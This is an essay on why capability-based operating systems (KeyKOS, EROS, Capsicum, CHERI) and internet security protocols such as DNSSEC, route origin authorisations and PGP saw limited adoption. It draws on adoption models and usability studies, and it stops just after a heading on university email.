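Tymshare began work on KeyKOS in 1975 under the name Gnosis. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues) lists three requirements: more accurate accounting than existing systems offered, round-the-clock service, and enough security for customers who distrusted each other to share a machine. These were Tymshare's own needs. A company that rents one computer to competing firms loses business if one can read another's files.

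The kernel kept track of capabilities, which KeyKOS called keys, and delivered messages between programs. To send a message, a program used a key for the recipient, and it could include up to four more keys in the message. A program also needed a key to use processor time or disk space. Holding a key was itself permission, so the kernel did not handle file names or check users' permissions. Only the kernel could see the bits that made up a key, so programs could not forge one.

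Every few minutes the kernel also saved the state of the whole machine, including running programs. At a Unix trade show in 1990, the company that then owned KeyKOS invited visitors to have the machine unplugged. Within 30 seconds of the power returning, it was working again with the same windows on the screen.

KeyKOS began running production applications on an IBM mainframe in January 1983. Several KeyKOS systems kept their programs running for more than three years, through power failures. The Computer History Museum's *Tymshare, Inc* attributes McDonnell Douglas's 1984 purchase of Tymshare to a recession and changing markets. A new company, Key Logic, took over KeyKOS in 1985.

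In 1988 Key Logic began rewriting the KeyKOS kernel in C, which made it easier to move to smaller machines. The company had a version running after ten staff-months of work, then set the project aside. It resumed work in July 1990 on a different processor. By the end of that year, KeyKOS ran on IBM mainframes and on Motorola's 88000 chips, and it could run Unix on both. But Motorola abandoned the 88000 within a few years.

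KeyKOS did not last as a product. Agorics, a later company, licensed the system and its patents and used the ideas in software for online business. The engineers wrote much more about the design of KeyKOS than about its sales, so it is difficult to tell how much a lack of customers contributed to its end, as opposed to bad luck and a small company's shortage of money.

### EROS and Coyotos

Jonathan Shapiro, who helped write the paper on the KeyKOS kernel, began EROS at the University of Pennsylvania in 1991 and continued it at Johns Hopkins. EROS brought the KeyKOS design to ordinary PC processors, and in 2000 Shapiro and Sam Weber published a formal verification of its confinement mechanism. But nobody deployed EROS outside research, and work on it stopped in 2005.

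Shapiro's next system, Coyotos, removed some constraints that 1970s hardware had imposed. In the mailing-list discussion *Opinions sought*, Shapiro (2025) explains that KeyKOS had only two kinds of storage, one for data and one for keys. At installation, its engineers fixed how much of the disk each kind would get. A hundred megabytes was then a very big disk, and every extra kind of object risked wasting part of it. So KeyKOS represented a running program as an arrangement of three key containers, and the kernel needed a lot of code to keep these arrangements valid. Coyotos made programs a separate kind of object and added support for running on several processors at once.

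Coyotos ran on two families of processors. In August 2025 Shapiro was still deciding whether to port it to current processors and write a book about how it works.

### Why so few people used them

Early capability systems had trouble with speed and usability before they reached a market. In *Reflections on an Operating System Design*, Lampson and Sturgis (1976) look back on the Cal system, which they and their colleagues built at Berkeley between 1968 and 1971. They wanted it to compete with the manufacturer's own operating system for the Control Data 6400 and to run that system's programs unchanged. They had calculated that the machine could serve 200 people doing simple interactive work, but by the end it could support about 15.

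The money ran out in November 1971 because the computer centre could not put the system into service. Lampson and Sturgis give three reasons. The design contained many untested ideas, and there was no time to rebuild the parts that turned out slow. The managers were inexperienced and sometimes put what looked interesting ahead of what was essential. The team also did not realise that "a kernel is not the same thing as an operating system", and badly underestimated the work of making Cal usable by ordinary programmers. In its last three months the system crashed 18 times. Fourteen of the crashes came from layers above the kernel, which stayed in good working order.

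Slowness is a weaker explanation for why the later systems weren't widely adopted. Hardy writes that KeyKOS consistently matched or beat the performance of the operating systems it replaced. He was describing his employer's product, but commercial customers did run their work on it. He also writes that he and his colleagues had expected capabilities to fill most of the machine's storage, but their systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists.

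Key Logic ran Unix on top of KeyKOS so that customers could keep their programs. This protected one copy of Unix from another, but a compiler inside a copy still opened files by name with all the permissions of its user, and a customer could still trick it into misusing them. Developers had to restructure their programs to get the finer protection, so KeyKOS was rarely both compatible with existing software and much safer than its rivals.

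Shapiro estimates that creating a new set of applications is "a multi-billion dollar problem". Matt Rice, another participant in the discussion, points out that the people developing capability systems do most of their daily work on other systems, so they don't run into the annoyances of capability systems or build the tools that would fix them. Moving to a capability system also poses a coordination problem that buyers of high-assurance kernels mostly did not face. Many people might be happy to use a capability system if their usual programs already ran well on it, but developers have little reason to rewrite those programs for a system with no users.

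Jasvir Nagra, who has argued for capability designs, describes in the same discussion how individual projects reach this point. Some designers start by saying that their system is simple and doesn't need delegation, so access lists are enough. When it later does need delegation, too much already depends on the access lists. Other designers see from the start that capabilities would affect everything else, including other companies' software, and reject them for that reason. Nagra says he may be exaggerating, but that he has heard both answers many times.

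The designs were also hard to learn. Rajunas and colleagues report that newcomers complained about the vocabulary of KeyKOS, which included a component called the "domain creator creator", but say they kept the terms because the concepts really were different. The programmer Chip Morningstar, writing on the blog Habitat Chronicles (2017), says that even the word "capability" causes trouble and tells readers to concentrate on the underlying ideas. He also thinks some of the opposition had less to do with the merits than with academic tribalism and people's dislike of being told they are doing everything wrong.

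Supporters disagree about how much of the difficulty is inherent. Mark Miller, who wrote the paper on capability myths with Shapiro and Ka-Ping Yee, became disillusioned when he tried to teach the KeyKOS style of programming. It requires programmers to account explicitly for memory that most modern languages manage automatically, and he thinks this has held back both KeyKOS and its successors. Shapiro replies that a few standard components can do this work for almost every application. If Miller is right, the design was partly flawed in practice, which would be harder to fix than the shortage of ready-made software that Shapiro blames.

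Business conditions also worked against these systems. *Extracting the Lessons of Multics* (Shapiro, 2004) attributes the failure of Multics to economics rather than, as Boebert suggested, to an American taste for "crap in a hurry". The contract for Multics dated from 1964, but the system did not reach the market until 1973. By then Digital Equipment Corporation was selling small computers that a single department could afford. Multics was expensive, depended on one manufacturer's hardware, and assumed that many people would share a central machine. The cheap processors of the time lacked even basic protection features, so the security of Multics could not simply be moved to them.

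KeyKOS faced much the same change ten years later. It solved the problems of a company whose customers shared mainframes, just as those customers were buying their own machines. Someone with a personal computer and no network connection had fewer other users to guard against. Shapiro argues that the lessons of Multics did not seem relevant again until machines were always online, and by then the world depended on a large amount of insecure software.

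The cost of replacing existing software was a bigger obstacle to capability systems than a lack of threats. EROS was available in the early 2000s, when worms were spreading through Windows machines around the world, but nobody adopted it. Switching by then meant replacing two decades of software. For a typical company, patching Windows was probably cheaper than moving to a system with almost no applications, so it was reasonable not to switch. Shapiro also concedes that Microsoft and Apple have since become much better at security, which leaves a new system with less to offer.

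### Capabilities inside ordinary systems

Hardy warned against adding capabilities to traditional mechanisms. He wrote that some systems that tried it suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages, and he thought capabilities had to be the foundation. The capability systems people use today mostly add capabilities to traditional mechanisms anyway.

Capsicum is part of FreeBSD, a free version of Unix, and builds on Unix file descriptors. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a number it then uses to read or write the file. Miller and colleagues had called descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. A program that uses Capsicum first opens everything it needs and then enters a restricted mode, which it cannot leave. In that mode, it can no longer open arbitrary files by name and can do only what its existing descriptors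 allow. Unmodified programs run as before.

As of 2026, Capsicum's main users are FreeBSD's own developers. They use it to confine system tools such as tcpdump, which inspects network traffic and so has to process data that an attacker may have written. Google engineers prepared a version of Capsicum for Linux, but Linux's developers did not adopt it.

CHERI, a project from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, builds capabilities into the processor. Software normally refers to memory by numerical address, and the processor will fetch whatever is there as long as the program as a whole may read it. A CHERI processor replaces the plain address with a capability that also records how far the program may read or write from that point. Developers can often recompile existing C programs for CHERI with modest changes. CHERIoT (2024), a version for small embedded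 devices, uses capabilities to keep third-party code in separate compartments. A malicious component from a supplier cannot access memory for which it holds no capability.

CHERI needs a new processor, so chip makers, operating systems and compilers all have to change, a coordination problem that Capsicum avoids. Edge's *CHERI with a Linux on top* (2025) reports that engineers were still working on Linux for CHERI in September 2025. CHERI's users are still mainly researchers and developers of embedded devices, and ordinary phones and laptops do not have it. Small devices may be the best place to start. Marc Stiegler, a long-standing advocate of capabilities, argued in the 2025 discussion that new systems should begin there because there is less existing software to accommodate.

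Hardened JavaScript applies the idea to a programming language. A web application may include hundreds of packages written by strangers, and in ordinary JavaScript each can usually reach the same global objects as the application's own code. Google's earlier Caja project had tried to remove this shared access. *Google Caja*, an account of that work, calls it "a tough job", because most languages are full of objects that any code can reach without being given them. Hardened JavaScript locks the language's built-in objects so that no package can tamper with them, and each package gets only the further objects that the application gives it. It runs on standard JavaScript engines.

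As of 2026, its users are mostly in cryptocurrency, where one malicious package can steal money immediately. MetaMask, a widely used wallet, uses it through a tool called LavaMoat to isolate packages. Miller and his colleagues use it on a blockchain platform, under a kernel modelled partly on KeyKOS.

Sharing links may be the most familiar capabilities. John Kemp (2025) lists those of Google Docs and Dropbox among deployed examples in *Capabilities in production systems*. Such a link identifies a document and lets anyone who holds the link open it, with no account or access list involved. Because the link is only text, its holder can forward it to anyone, and the service cannot check whether the owner would have agreed. KeyKOS prevented this by keeping keys separate from data.

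The largest deployment is L4, a family of small kernels that users never see. Some of them adopted capabilities, and Shapiro puts the number of devices running L4 kernels at more than a billion. In phones, they mainly protect the part of the system that checks software at startup. He considers L4 a success at isolating one large piece of software from another, with the familiar operating system still running on top. But he thinks neither the L4 nor the CHERI developers have really taken on KeyKOS's goal of building applications from many small parts that hold only the access they need.

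## Internet security protocols whose value depends on other adopters

Many internet security technologies give a lone adopter far less protection than KeyKOS, which protected a company even if no other company used it. A signature on a message protects nobody until the recipient checks it, and checking achieves little while most senders do not sign. Engineers faced this problem when they tried to secure the internet's domain name system and its routing system. Some of their designs spread much further than others, and comparing them helps separate the effect of waiting for other adopters from other reasons a technology can go unused.

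### The tipping point

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) presents a simple model of adoption. User i incurs a fixed cost cᵢ to adopt a technology and receives a benefit bᵢ(A), where A is the set of users who have adopted it. The benefit never falls as the set grows. Users can see who has adopted, can switch at any moment and lose nothing by waiting, so user i adopts once bᵢ(A) exceeds cᵢ. Adoption can therefore spread only if users can join in an order in which each gains on joining, and it never starts if no user would gain by adopting first.

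To draw the benefit as a curve, Ozment and Schechter assume that all users are alike and that only the share of adopters, x, matters. They also assume that each new adopter adds less than the one before:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

M is the benefit to each user when everyone has adopted, and Q is set so that the benefit curve runs from zero to M. The tipping point is the share of adopters above which the benefit of adopting exceeds the cost for the next user. For a fixed cost c, this share is x = (e^c − 1) / (e^M − 1).

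The following example uses invented numbers, with M = 3 throughout. The penalty 2(1 − x) is the loss from rejecting unsigned messages from people who have not adopted the protocol, and it shrinks as more of them adopt it.

| Case | Cost to the next adopter | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | 1.5 | about 18% |
| Original cost plus penalty | 1.5 + 2(1 − x) | about 54% |
| Reduced cost | 0.5 | about 3% |
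| Reduced cost plus penalty | 0.5 + 2(1 − x) | about 30% |

Cutting the cost by two-thirds nearly removes the obstacle for an ordinary technology. With the penalty, a protocol given the same cut still needs almost a third of all users before another user gains by joining. The results also depend on how the benefit grows with adoption. If it rose in a straight line, the tipping point in the first case would be 50 percent instead of 18.

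### Why authentication is harder

The penalty applies to authentication, which lets the recipient of a message verify who sent it and that nobody altered it. Suppose Bob checks signatures on his email and gets an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs everything she sends, but it may well be genuine if she has never adopted signing.

When Bob receives an unsigned email that claims to be from Alice, he cannot tell whether it is forged or Alice does not sign her mail, unless he knows whether she has adopted the protocol. If he accepts unsigned mail, a forger can leave off the signature, so Bob gains almost nothing from checking signatures. If he rejects it, he loses contact with everyone who does not sign, which at the start is nearly everyone.

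Someone using a security protocol needs a secure way to find out who else has adopted it. SSH, the remote login tool, partly solved this problem because people mostly return to the same servers, and the software keeps a record of which ones have identified themselves before. Email users often hear from strangers, so a record of past contacts helps them less.

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get a technology past its tipping point:

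1. A global mandate requires everyone to adopt and penalises those who refuse.
2. A partial mandate covers a group large enough for others to follow voluntarily.
3. Bundling combines the technology with something that benefits early adopters.
4. Subnetwork adoption starts inside an organisation that gains enough from its own internal use. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices.
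5. Coordination brings separate organisations together to adopt at the same time.
6. A subsidy lowers the cost, for example by paying for free software.

The model also allows for externalities, so some users may be worse off even after everyone adopts. The gains are often spread over too many people for anyone to collect the money to compensate the losers, so a mandate without funding will meet resistance.

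### The stag hunt

Avramopoulos (2012), in *Architectural innovation*, proposes a different reason why good protocols stall. He compares adoption to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter can catch a hare alone but needs the others to catch a deer. In its simplest version, a new protocol works only if every player adopts it. Take a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1.5, again as invented numbers, and add an insurance policy that costs 0.2 and pays 3 if adoption fails:

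| Choice | Payoff if everyone else adopts | Payoff if somebody holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Adopt with insurance | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Keep the old protocol | 0 | 0 |

Without the insurance, the game has two stable outcomes, in which either everyone adopts or nobody does. In both, no player gains by switching alone. All the players prefer universal adoption, so it is puzzling that the internet so often ends up with none.

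Avramopoulos rejects short-sightedness as the reason networks don't adopt these protocols, citing how computers share crowded links. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, senders slow down when a link is congested. In his example, two senders who slow down get 50 units of capacity each. If one ignored congestion, it could take 90 and leave the other 10, but if both did, they would get only 15 each. Most senders do slow down, and he infers that they foresee retaliation. He concludes that risk aversion blocks adoption, because people tend to prefer a sure outcome to a better but uncertain one. The history of failed protocols also gives each network a reason to doubt that others will follow.

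Insurance removes the risk of adopting a new protocol that too few others adopt. Anyone who planned to keep the old protocol does better by adopting the new one with insurance. Once everyone intends to adopt, each player can save the premium by dropping the policy, so the only stable outcome is that everyone adopts and nobody is insured. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) adds a second mechanism, an election in which the players can make binding commitments.

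The evidence from TCP is too weak to support this argument, because operating systems come with the congestion rules built in and most senders never made the choice that the game describes. An insurer would also face claims from every policyholder at once if one important network did not adopt. More fundamentally, the stag hunt assumes that everyone would gain if everyone adopted, whereas Ozment and Schechter allow for users who would still lose.

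### DNSSEC and the chain of signatures

The Domain Name System (DNS) converts a name such as www.example.com into the numerical address of a computer. A laptop usually sends its request to a resolver, a server that finds the answer and keeps a copy for the next person who asks. Internet providers run resolvers for their customers, and companies such as Google run public ones.

The original design of the Domain Name System (DNS) had no way to prove that an answer was genuine. An attacker who controls a café's Wi-Fi can reply with the address of their own machine, and one who gets a false answer into a resolver's cache can misdirect everyone who uses that resolver.

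The Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let the resolver detect such forgeries. The resolver starts with one public key, which belongs to the root at the top of the naming hierarchy, and works downwards:

1. The root's signature confirms a fingerprint of the key for .com.
2. The .com signature confirms a fingerprint of the key for example.com.
3. The example.com signature confirms the address of www.example.com.

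An attacker without the private keys cannot forge these signatures. Signed lists of existing records also prevent an attacker from hiding one.

DNSSEC mostly avoids Bob's problem with unsigned mail because a signed parent domain certifies whether each domain below it uses DNSSEC. A resolver can therefore accept unsigned answers from domains that do not sign and reject them from domains that do. Ozment and Schechter hoped other protocols could build on this by letting a domain publish a signed statement that its website or email always authenticates itself. Others could then require authentication from that domain without cutting off domains that had made no such statement.

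The difficulty was that the chain runs through many organisations, few of which had much to gain:

| Party | What it has to do | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN, which coordinates the root | Get the root signed | A mistake could disrupt the whole internet |
| Registry, such as Verisign for .com | Sign its own records and publish the fingerprints of its customers' keys | Higher running costs and little immediate benefit |
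| Registrar, which sells domain names | Pass each customer's fingerprint to the registry | Few customers ask for it |
| Domain owner or its DNS provider | Sign the domain's records and replace the keys when needed | A mistake can make the domain unreachable |
| Resolver operator | Check the signatures | Extra delay, and failed lookups when a domain makes a mistake |

Even then, the last step from the resolver to the user's device remains exposed. Users' devices generally do not check the signatures themselves, according to a 2023 presentation at RIPE, a forum for network operators.

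DNSSEC also took a long time to become practical. Yang, Osterweil and colleagues report in *Deploying Cryptography in Internet-Scale Systems* that work began in the mid-1990s and went through three rounds of revision before the standard was completed in March 2005. An early version stored the parent domain's signature in the child domain's records, so if .com had changed its key, it would have had to contact tens of millions of domains. Later versions store fingerprints of the child domains' keys with the parent, which can re-sign them without contacting the children.

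A domain owner who signed early with DNSSEC gained little until every level above had signed too, and the root was not signed until 2010. Engineers called signed domains beneath an unsigned parent "islands of security", and resolver operators had to enter the key for each island by hand.

Signing also made configuration mistakes more serious. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that at least 15 percent of domains had errors in the records they shared with their parent zones. Ordinary DNS usually works despite such errors because a resolver needs only one correct server, but with DNSSEC a wrong key fingerprint can make the whole domain fail.

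To replace the key that matches the parent's fingerprint, the owner publishes the new key beside the old one and waits for resolvers' stored copies to expire. The parent then publishes the new fingerprint, and the owner waits again before removing the old key. If the owner takes a step too soon, resolvers may be unable to verify signatures. In Ozment and Schechter's model, the cost of adoption is fixed, but here part of it rises with adoption, because an owner's mistake affects more people as more resolvers check signatures.

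### More than twenty years later

In 2006 Ozment and Schechter expected subsidies, partial mandates and bundling together to bring DNSSEC into widespread use among those who would benefit from it, and were unsure only how quickly this would happen. The US government was already funding free DNSSEC software and considering requiring its own agencies to use the protocol.

*Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, reports that resolvers checked DNSSEC signatures for 36 percent of users by 2025. Only 7 percent of domains had a complete chain of signatures from their parent. The 7 percent is a better measure of what domain owners chose, because checking is mostly up to whoever runs the resolver, and one operator's decision can cover millions of people.

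Coordination does not explain this gap well. The top of the chain has been signed for years, and a domain owner who signs today can protect more than a third of users from forged answers. That share, 36 percent, would be well past the basic tipping point of 18 percent in the invented example above. Real benefits and costs may be very different, but owners who were only waiting for resolvers to start checking signatures should have responded more strongly by now.

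APNIC's post attributes the low use of DNSSEC mainly to the work involved. A domain owner who wants it may have to follow unfamiliar steps by hand with several companies, then repeat them when the key changes. In CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* (2026), Ramil Mastiyev likewise describes DNSSEC as an open-ended maintenance commitment. He checked 905 domains and found that 33.8 percent of those belonging to governments outside the US mandate were signed, compared with 20.4 percent for the largest cloud companies and 2.9 percent for sports brands. Mastiyev infers that signing depends more on whether an organisation treats it as routine than on its technical skill. That is plausible, but he picked the sample himself and didn't measure whether the organisations treated signing as routine.

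Software can now do much of the work of maintaining DNSSEC. A domain publishes a signed request to change the key fingerprint held by its parent, and the parent checks the request and makes the change. Registries for several national domains, including Switzerland's .ch and Sweden's .se, run such systems successfully. Many of these registries are in countries where DNSSEC was already common, so their high adoption rates do not show how much automation would achieve elsewhere. Registries for general domains need ICANN's approval first, including the registry for .com, which has 159.4 million names, 42 percent of the world's total. The IETF has published guidelines, RFC 10026, meant to make approval easier.

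### Did HTTPS make DNSSEC unnecessary?

Domain owners may also need DNSSEC less than its designers expected. In APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), Geoff Huston argues that Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind HTTPS, now largely serves DNSSEC's purpose. A forged DNS answer can still send a bank customer's browser to an attacker's machine, but that machine normally has no valid certificate for the bank's name, so the browser displays a warning instead of the page. TLS gives the bank both this protection and encryption without waiting for its registry or its customers' resolvers to support DNSSEC.

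Defenders of DNSSEC reply that the two technologies protect different things. Callas (2025), in *New SSL/TLS certs to each live no longer than 47 days*, praises Huston's essay but points out that TLS protects an application while DNSSEC protects an address. HTTPS certificates also often depend on the DNS. Before issuing one, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, usually by looking it up. An attacker who deceives the authority during this check may get a genuine certificate for somebody else's site. Certificate authorities now have to check DNSSEC signatures where they exist, which gives domain owners a new reason to sign.

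The critics' evidence is also disputed. In the mailing-list discussion *Against against DNS*, Wouters (2025) says that Huston left several errors uncorrected and that a well-known list of DNSSEC outages includes ordinary DNS and routing failures. Another message in the same discussion argues that older objections have weakened since the root was signed in 2010 and DANE was later standardised.

DANE lets a domain owner publish a server's key in the DNS, protected by DNSSEC, so that browsers can verify the site without relying only on outside certificate authorities. In APNIC's *DNS-OARC 30* (2019), Huston agrees with the engineer Shumon Huque that DANE was what made DNSSEC worth the effort. Ozment and Schechter had recommended this kind of bundling. But browser makers objected to the time it takes to check the DNSSEC chain, and the major browsers did not adopt DANE. DNS records that help detect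 forged email were useful without DNSSEC, so they gave domain owners little reason to sign their domains.

HTTPS does leave a gap, as DNSSEC's defenders say, but for a typical website the gap is small and rarely causes harm, while a mistake with DNSSEC can take the site offline that day. Many owners would probably not sign their domains even if everyone else had, which suggests that weak demand and awkward operation explain DNSSEC's low adoption better than a stag hunt does. Callas mentions the possibility that DNSSEC would have succeeded if engineers had finished it in the late 1990s and made support for TLS one of its goals.

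### BGPsec and route origin authorisations

After a resolver finds an address, networks still have to deliver traffic to it. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately managed networks, known as autonomous systems. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbours add their own network numbers to the path listed in the announcement and pass it on. BGP has no built-in check on these announcements, so a network can announce somebody else's addresses, by accident or on purpose, and draw in traffic meant for the owner.

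Secure BGP (S-BGP) was an early attempt to protect the whole path with signatures, and the later BGPsec standard takes the same approach. Each network signs the announcement it passes on, including the number of the network that will receive it. The recipient can then verify every step back to the origin. If one network in the middle does not take part, the chain of signatures breaks there.

Adopting S-BGP comes close to a real stag hunt. Avramopoulos points out that a network deploying it alone pays for it and gets no security. The benefit rises quickly as the connected group of adopters grows, but some network has to start the group.

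BGPsec faces other obstacles besides coordination. In *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly* (2025), published by the Dutch domain registry SIDN, the internet engineer Job Snijders says that BGPsec requires too much processing power for existing routers. The largest routers are updated only every 10 to 15 years, and nobody has built the tools to run BGPsec at the scale of the internet. The forged paths that BGPsec is designed to stop occur only a few times a year, by Snijders's estimate, while simple mistakes about who owns a block of addresses occur about 100 times a day.

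Route origin authorisations (ROAs) deal with these common mistakes. The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement naming the network allowed to announce it, and a public database lists the statement. Other networks can check each announcement against the database, a process called route origin validation. An announcement that matches a statement is valid, one that contradicts a statement is invalid, and one for a block with no statement is unknown. A filtering network drops invalid routes and keeps unknown ones.

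The three categories remove the penalty in Ozment and Schechter's model. A signed statement shows that the address holder has adopted, so a network can reject suspicious routes without cutting off everyone who has not signed. Holders need no new equipment to sign and usually do so on a registry's website. Every network that already filters routes then protects the holder, including networks several steps away.

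Large carriers also matter much more here than in a model where all users are alike. SIDN reports that the backbone providers and major internet providers already filter routes, which blocks many false ones before they reach smaller networks.

In February 2026, valid ROAs covered 60.3 percent of the world's IPv4 routes, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). Another 37.7 percent were unknown and 2.0 percent were invalid. Filtering was much less common, at 26.6 percent of the vantage points APNIC measures. These figures are compatible with SIDN's more optimistic account, which gives most weight to the networks that carry the most traffic.

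Signing routes is more widely adopted than filtering them because signing carries little risk. Filtering can cut off a legitimate customer who has filled in a form incorrectly, and the filtering network will get the complaint. Many managers may not know whether their own networks filter. Sweetser reports in *Pacific routing security sets a deadline* (2026) that he asked a room of Pacific telecom executives whether their networks filtered forged routes, and most were unsure. In APNIC's *Your elected leaders* (2026), he calls the remaining challenge "organizational rather than technical" and suggests that large providers write routing security into their contracts.

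### Indonesia's rise in 2025

Indonesia is a recent case of rapid signing. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) reports that ROA coverage there rose from 66.03 to 90.55 percent in the three months to the end of October 2025.

Indonesia's address registry, IDNIC, gave its members a website for signing route authorisations in 2020 and began an awareness campaign in 2021. *Securing The Indonesia Routing Table*, by the registry's chair, Lumintarjo, describes emails warning members that their routes were insecure, a button for fixing a missing or incorrect authorisation, and badges that showed whether a visitor's address had one. In 2025 the registry set out to reach 100 percent coverage. By its count, approaching members directly produced 3,641 authorisations, compared with 277 from social media and workshops combined.

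The Indonesia Internet Exchange (IIX), where 791 networks connect to swap traffic, drops invalid routes. In a meeting report, APNIC (2026) calls this policy a major "forcing function" behind the country's success. An exchange is well placed to filter routes because a filter on its central servers protects members who have not set up their own. Only 21.72 percent of Indonesian networks filtered invalid routes in October 2025, so the exchange gave address holders a reason to sign that most networks did not yet provide.

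But the policy does not require members to sign. Under its published rules, IIX accepts valid routes, drops invalid ones and checks unknown ones against older routing registries, so a member with no authorisation can still get its routes accepted. The rule mainly penalises members whose authorisations are wrong, though signing makes acceptance simpler. According to Lumintarjo's slides, the exchange accepts unknown routes "for now", and members may have signed partly because they expected a stricter rule.

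The timing also makes it doubtful that the exchange caused the jump. Both Lumintarjo and MANRS's *Routing Security SIG at APRICOT 2026, Jakarta, Indonesia* (2026) date the dropping of invalid routes to 2023, two years before the jump. APNIC's meeting report says the policy made sense once coverage had reached 89 to 90 percent, but coverage in 2023 was only 75 to 77 percent by the registry's own figures.

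The registry's figures show no jump in 2025. They rise from 1 percent in November 2020 to 64 percent by August 2021, then slowly to 86 percent in February 2025 and 90 percent a year later. A separate presentation by IDNIC-APJII (2025) put coverage at 83.4 percent in early 2025, months before APNIC measured 66 percent. The two organisations evidently count different things, and a few large networks signing late could have moved one measure much more than the other.

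Both sets of figures end near 90 percent, so the high coverage is well established, but the speed of the final rise is not. Coverage most likely rose because signing was easy and the registry kept asking, while the exchange made authorisations more useful and errors in them more harmful. APNIC notes that a country's filtering rate can climb rapidly once a few major carriers switch filtering on. Myanmar is an example, with the highest rate in South East Asia in early 2026, at 65 percent.

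### Protecting the rest of the path

Origin authorisations leave a weakness that BGPsec was meant to remove. An attacker can announce a false path that ends with the correct network's number, and the route will pass an origin check. In April 2026 somebody used a forged path to hijack addresses belonging to the telecom company Orange. SANOG's *The Puzzle Pieces* uses this incident to explain why networks need more than one kind of check.

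Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) is a less demanding way to check paths than BGPsec. Each network signs a list of the providers it pays to carry its traffic, and other networks use these lists to look for steps in a path that should not exist. ASPA mainly targets route leaks, in which a network wrongly passes one provider's routes to another. Snijders estimates that these happen about once a day. ASPA gives weaker assurance than BGPsec because networks do not sign the announcement as it travels, but routers do not have to produce or check signatures.

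In a review of 2025 for APNIC (2026), Snijders counts 556 networks with ASPA records, up from 87 a year earlier but still only about 0.5 percent of all networks. The specification was unfinished, and router makers had not yet added support to most of their products. However, the free software that many internet exchanges use could already check the records. Snijders told SIDN that if 100 large exchanges turned on this checking, the effect would be immediate and huge.

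## Encrypted email and the effort asked of users

Network operators and domain owners secure routes and domain names without most of the people they protect noticing, but encrypted email leaves much of the work to the people who write and read the messages. Phil Zimmermann released the best-known tool, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), in 1991. It provides end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Mail companies now commonly encrypt messages between servers, but they can still read the mail they store, and so can anyone who breaks into an account. PGP prevents this if both correspondents use it correctly.

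### What a PGP user has to do

Each PGP user has two mathematically linked keys, one public and one private. Other people use the public key to encrypt messages to its owner and to check the owner's signatures. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to decrypt incoming messages and sign outgoing ones.

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a signed and encrypted message. *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) found most of the pitfalls below in PGP 5.0, which had the icons and menus of ordinary consumer software.

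1. **Make keys.** Alice generates a pair and chooses a passphrase to protect the private key. If she forgets the passphrase, she can no longer read mail that people encrypt to her.
2. **Publish the public key.** Alice and Bob can each email their public key or upload it to a key server, a public directory. Nobody can delete a key from the server, so a beginner's experiments stay there for good.
3. **Obtain the other person's key.** Alice has to realise that she needs Bob's public key and that key servers exist. PGP 5.0 mentioned them only in a menu of key operations.
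4. **Check the key.** Anyone can upload a key under Bob's name. Alice can phone Bob and compare a short code calculated from the key, or rely on people she trusts who have signed it. If she accepts a forger's key, the forger can read her message. PGP 5.0 rated each key for "validity" and "trust", and it adjusted the first rating automatically under a policy that users could easily miss.
5. **Sign and encrypt.** Alice signs with her own private key and encrypts with Bob's public key. Ordinary locks open and close with the same key, so she may wrongly encrypt with her own. If she forgets to encrypt, she cannot take the message back.
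6. **Keep the private key safe.** If Alice loses it, mail encrypted to her becomes unreadable, and a thief who gets both the key and its passphrase can read that mail. She can publish a notice revoking the key, but she needs the private key to create the notice, so she should prepare one in advance. PGP 5.0 advised users to keep a backup away from the main disk, then offered a folder on that disk as the default place to save it.

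S/MIME, the rival standard, removes some of this work. A certificate authority vouches for Alice's key, and her mail program attaches the certificate to the messages she signs, so Bob's program can collect her key automatically. Alice still has to obtain a certificate, install it on every device she uses and replace it when it expires.

### Experiments with newcomers

Whitten and Tygar asked twelve people to play the coordinator of a political campaign and send a secret itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted email. All were experienced email users, but none could explain the difference between public and private keys. They had 90 minutes and could consult the manuals. A researcher posing as the colleagues answered questions by email and complained when a message arrived unreadable or unencrypted.

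Four of the twelve succeeded, two of them only after fairly explicit hints. Three sent the secret unencrypted while working out how to use the software. Two noticed the mistake immediately, while the third seemed to believe that PGP had encrypted the message automatically. Seven encrypted messages using only their own public key, and another made a new key pair for each colleague. Eight fetched their colleagues' keys, but only three of the eight wondered aloud whether the keys were genuine.

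Twelve people are too few for a precise failure rate. But the participants had a reason to encrypt and 90 minutes set aside for it, so lack of interest is a poor explanation for their failures. As Whitten and Tygar point out, people ordinarily sit down to send email, not to manage their security, so they would probably give up sooner than the participants did.

Sixteen years later, *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. Ten pairs of friends, all students, took part, with the two members of each pair in separate rooms. One had to send the other sensitive details for a tax return, such as a Social Security number, and receive an encrypted reply. Each pair had 30 to 45 minutes.

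The one pair that succeeded needed the full 45 minutes, and it was the only pair with a member who had already learned about public-key cryptography. Seven pairs, including the successful one, mistakenly encrypted with the sender's own key. In two pairs, the recipient did not realise they had to install Mailvelope to read the message. One participant emailed his private key and its password to his friend, so anyone who intercepted that email could have read everything encrypted to the participant.

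The lower success rate does not show that PGP had become harder to use, because these participants had less time and received no hints from researchers. Both correspondents were also beginners, as they often would be in practice. One participant said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." A phone call is a good alternative to PGP for most private messages between friends.

### Twenty-seven years of university email

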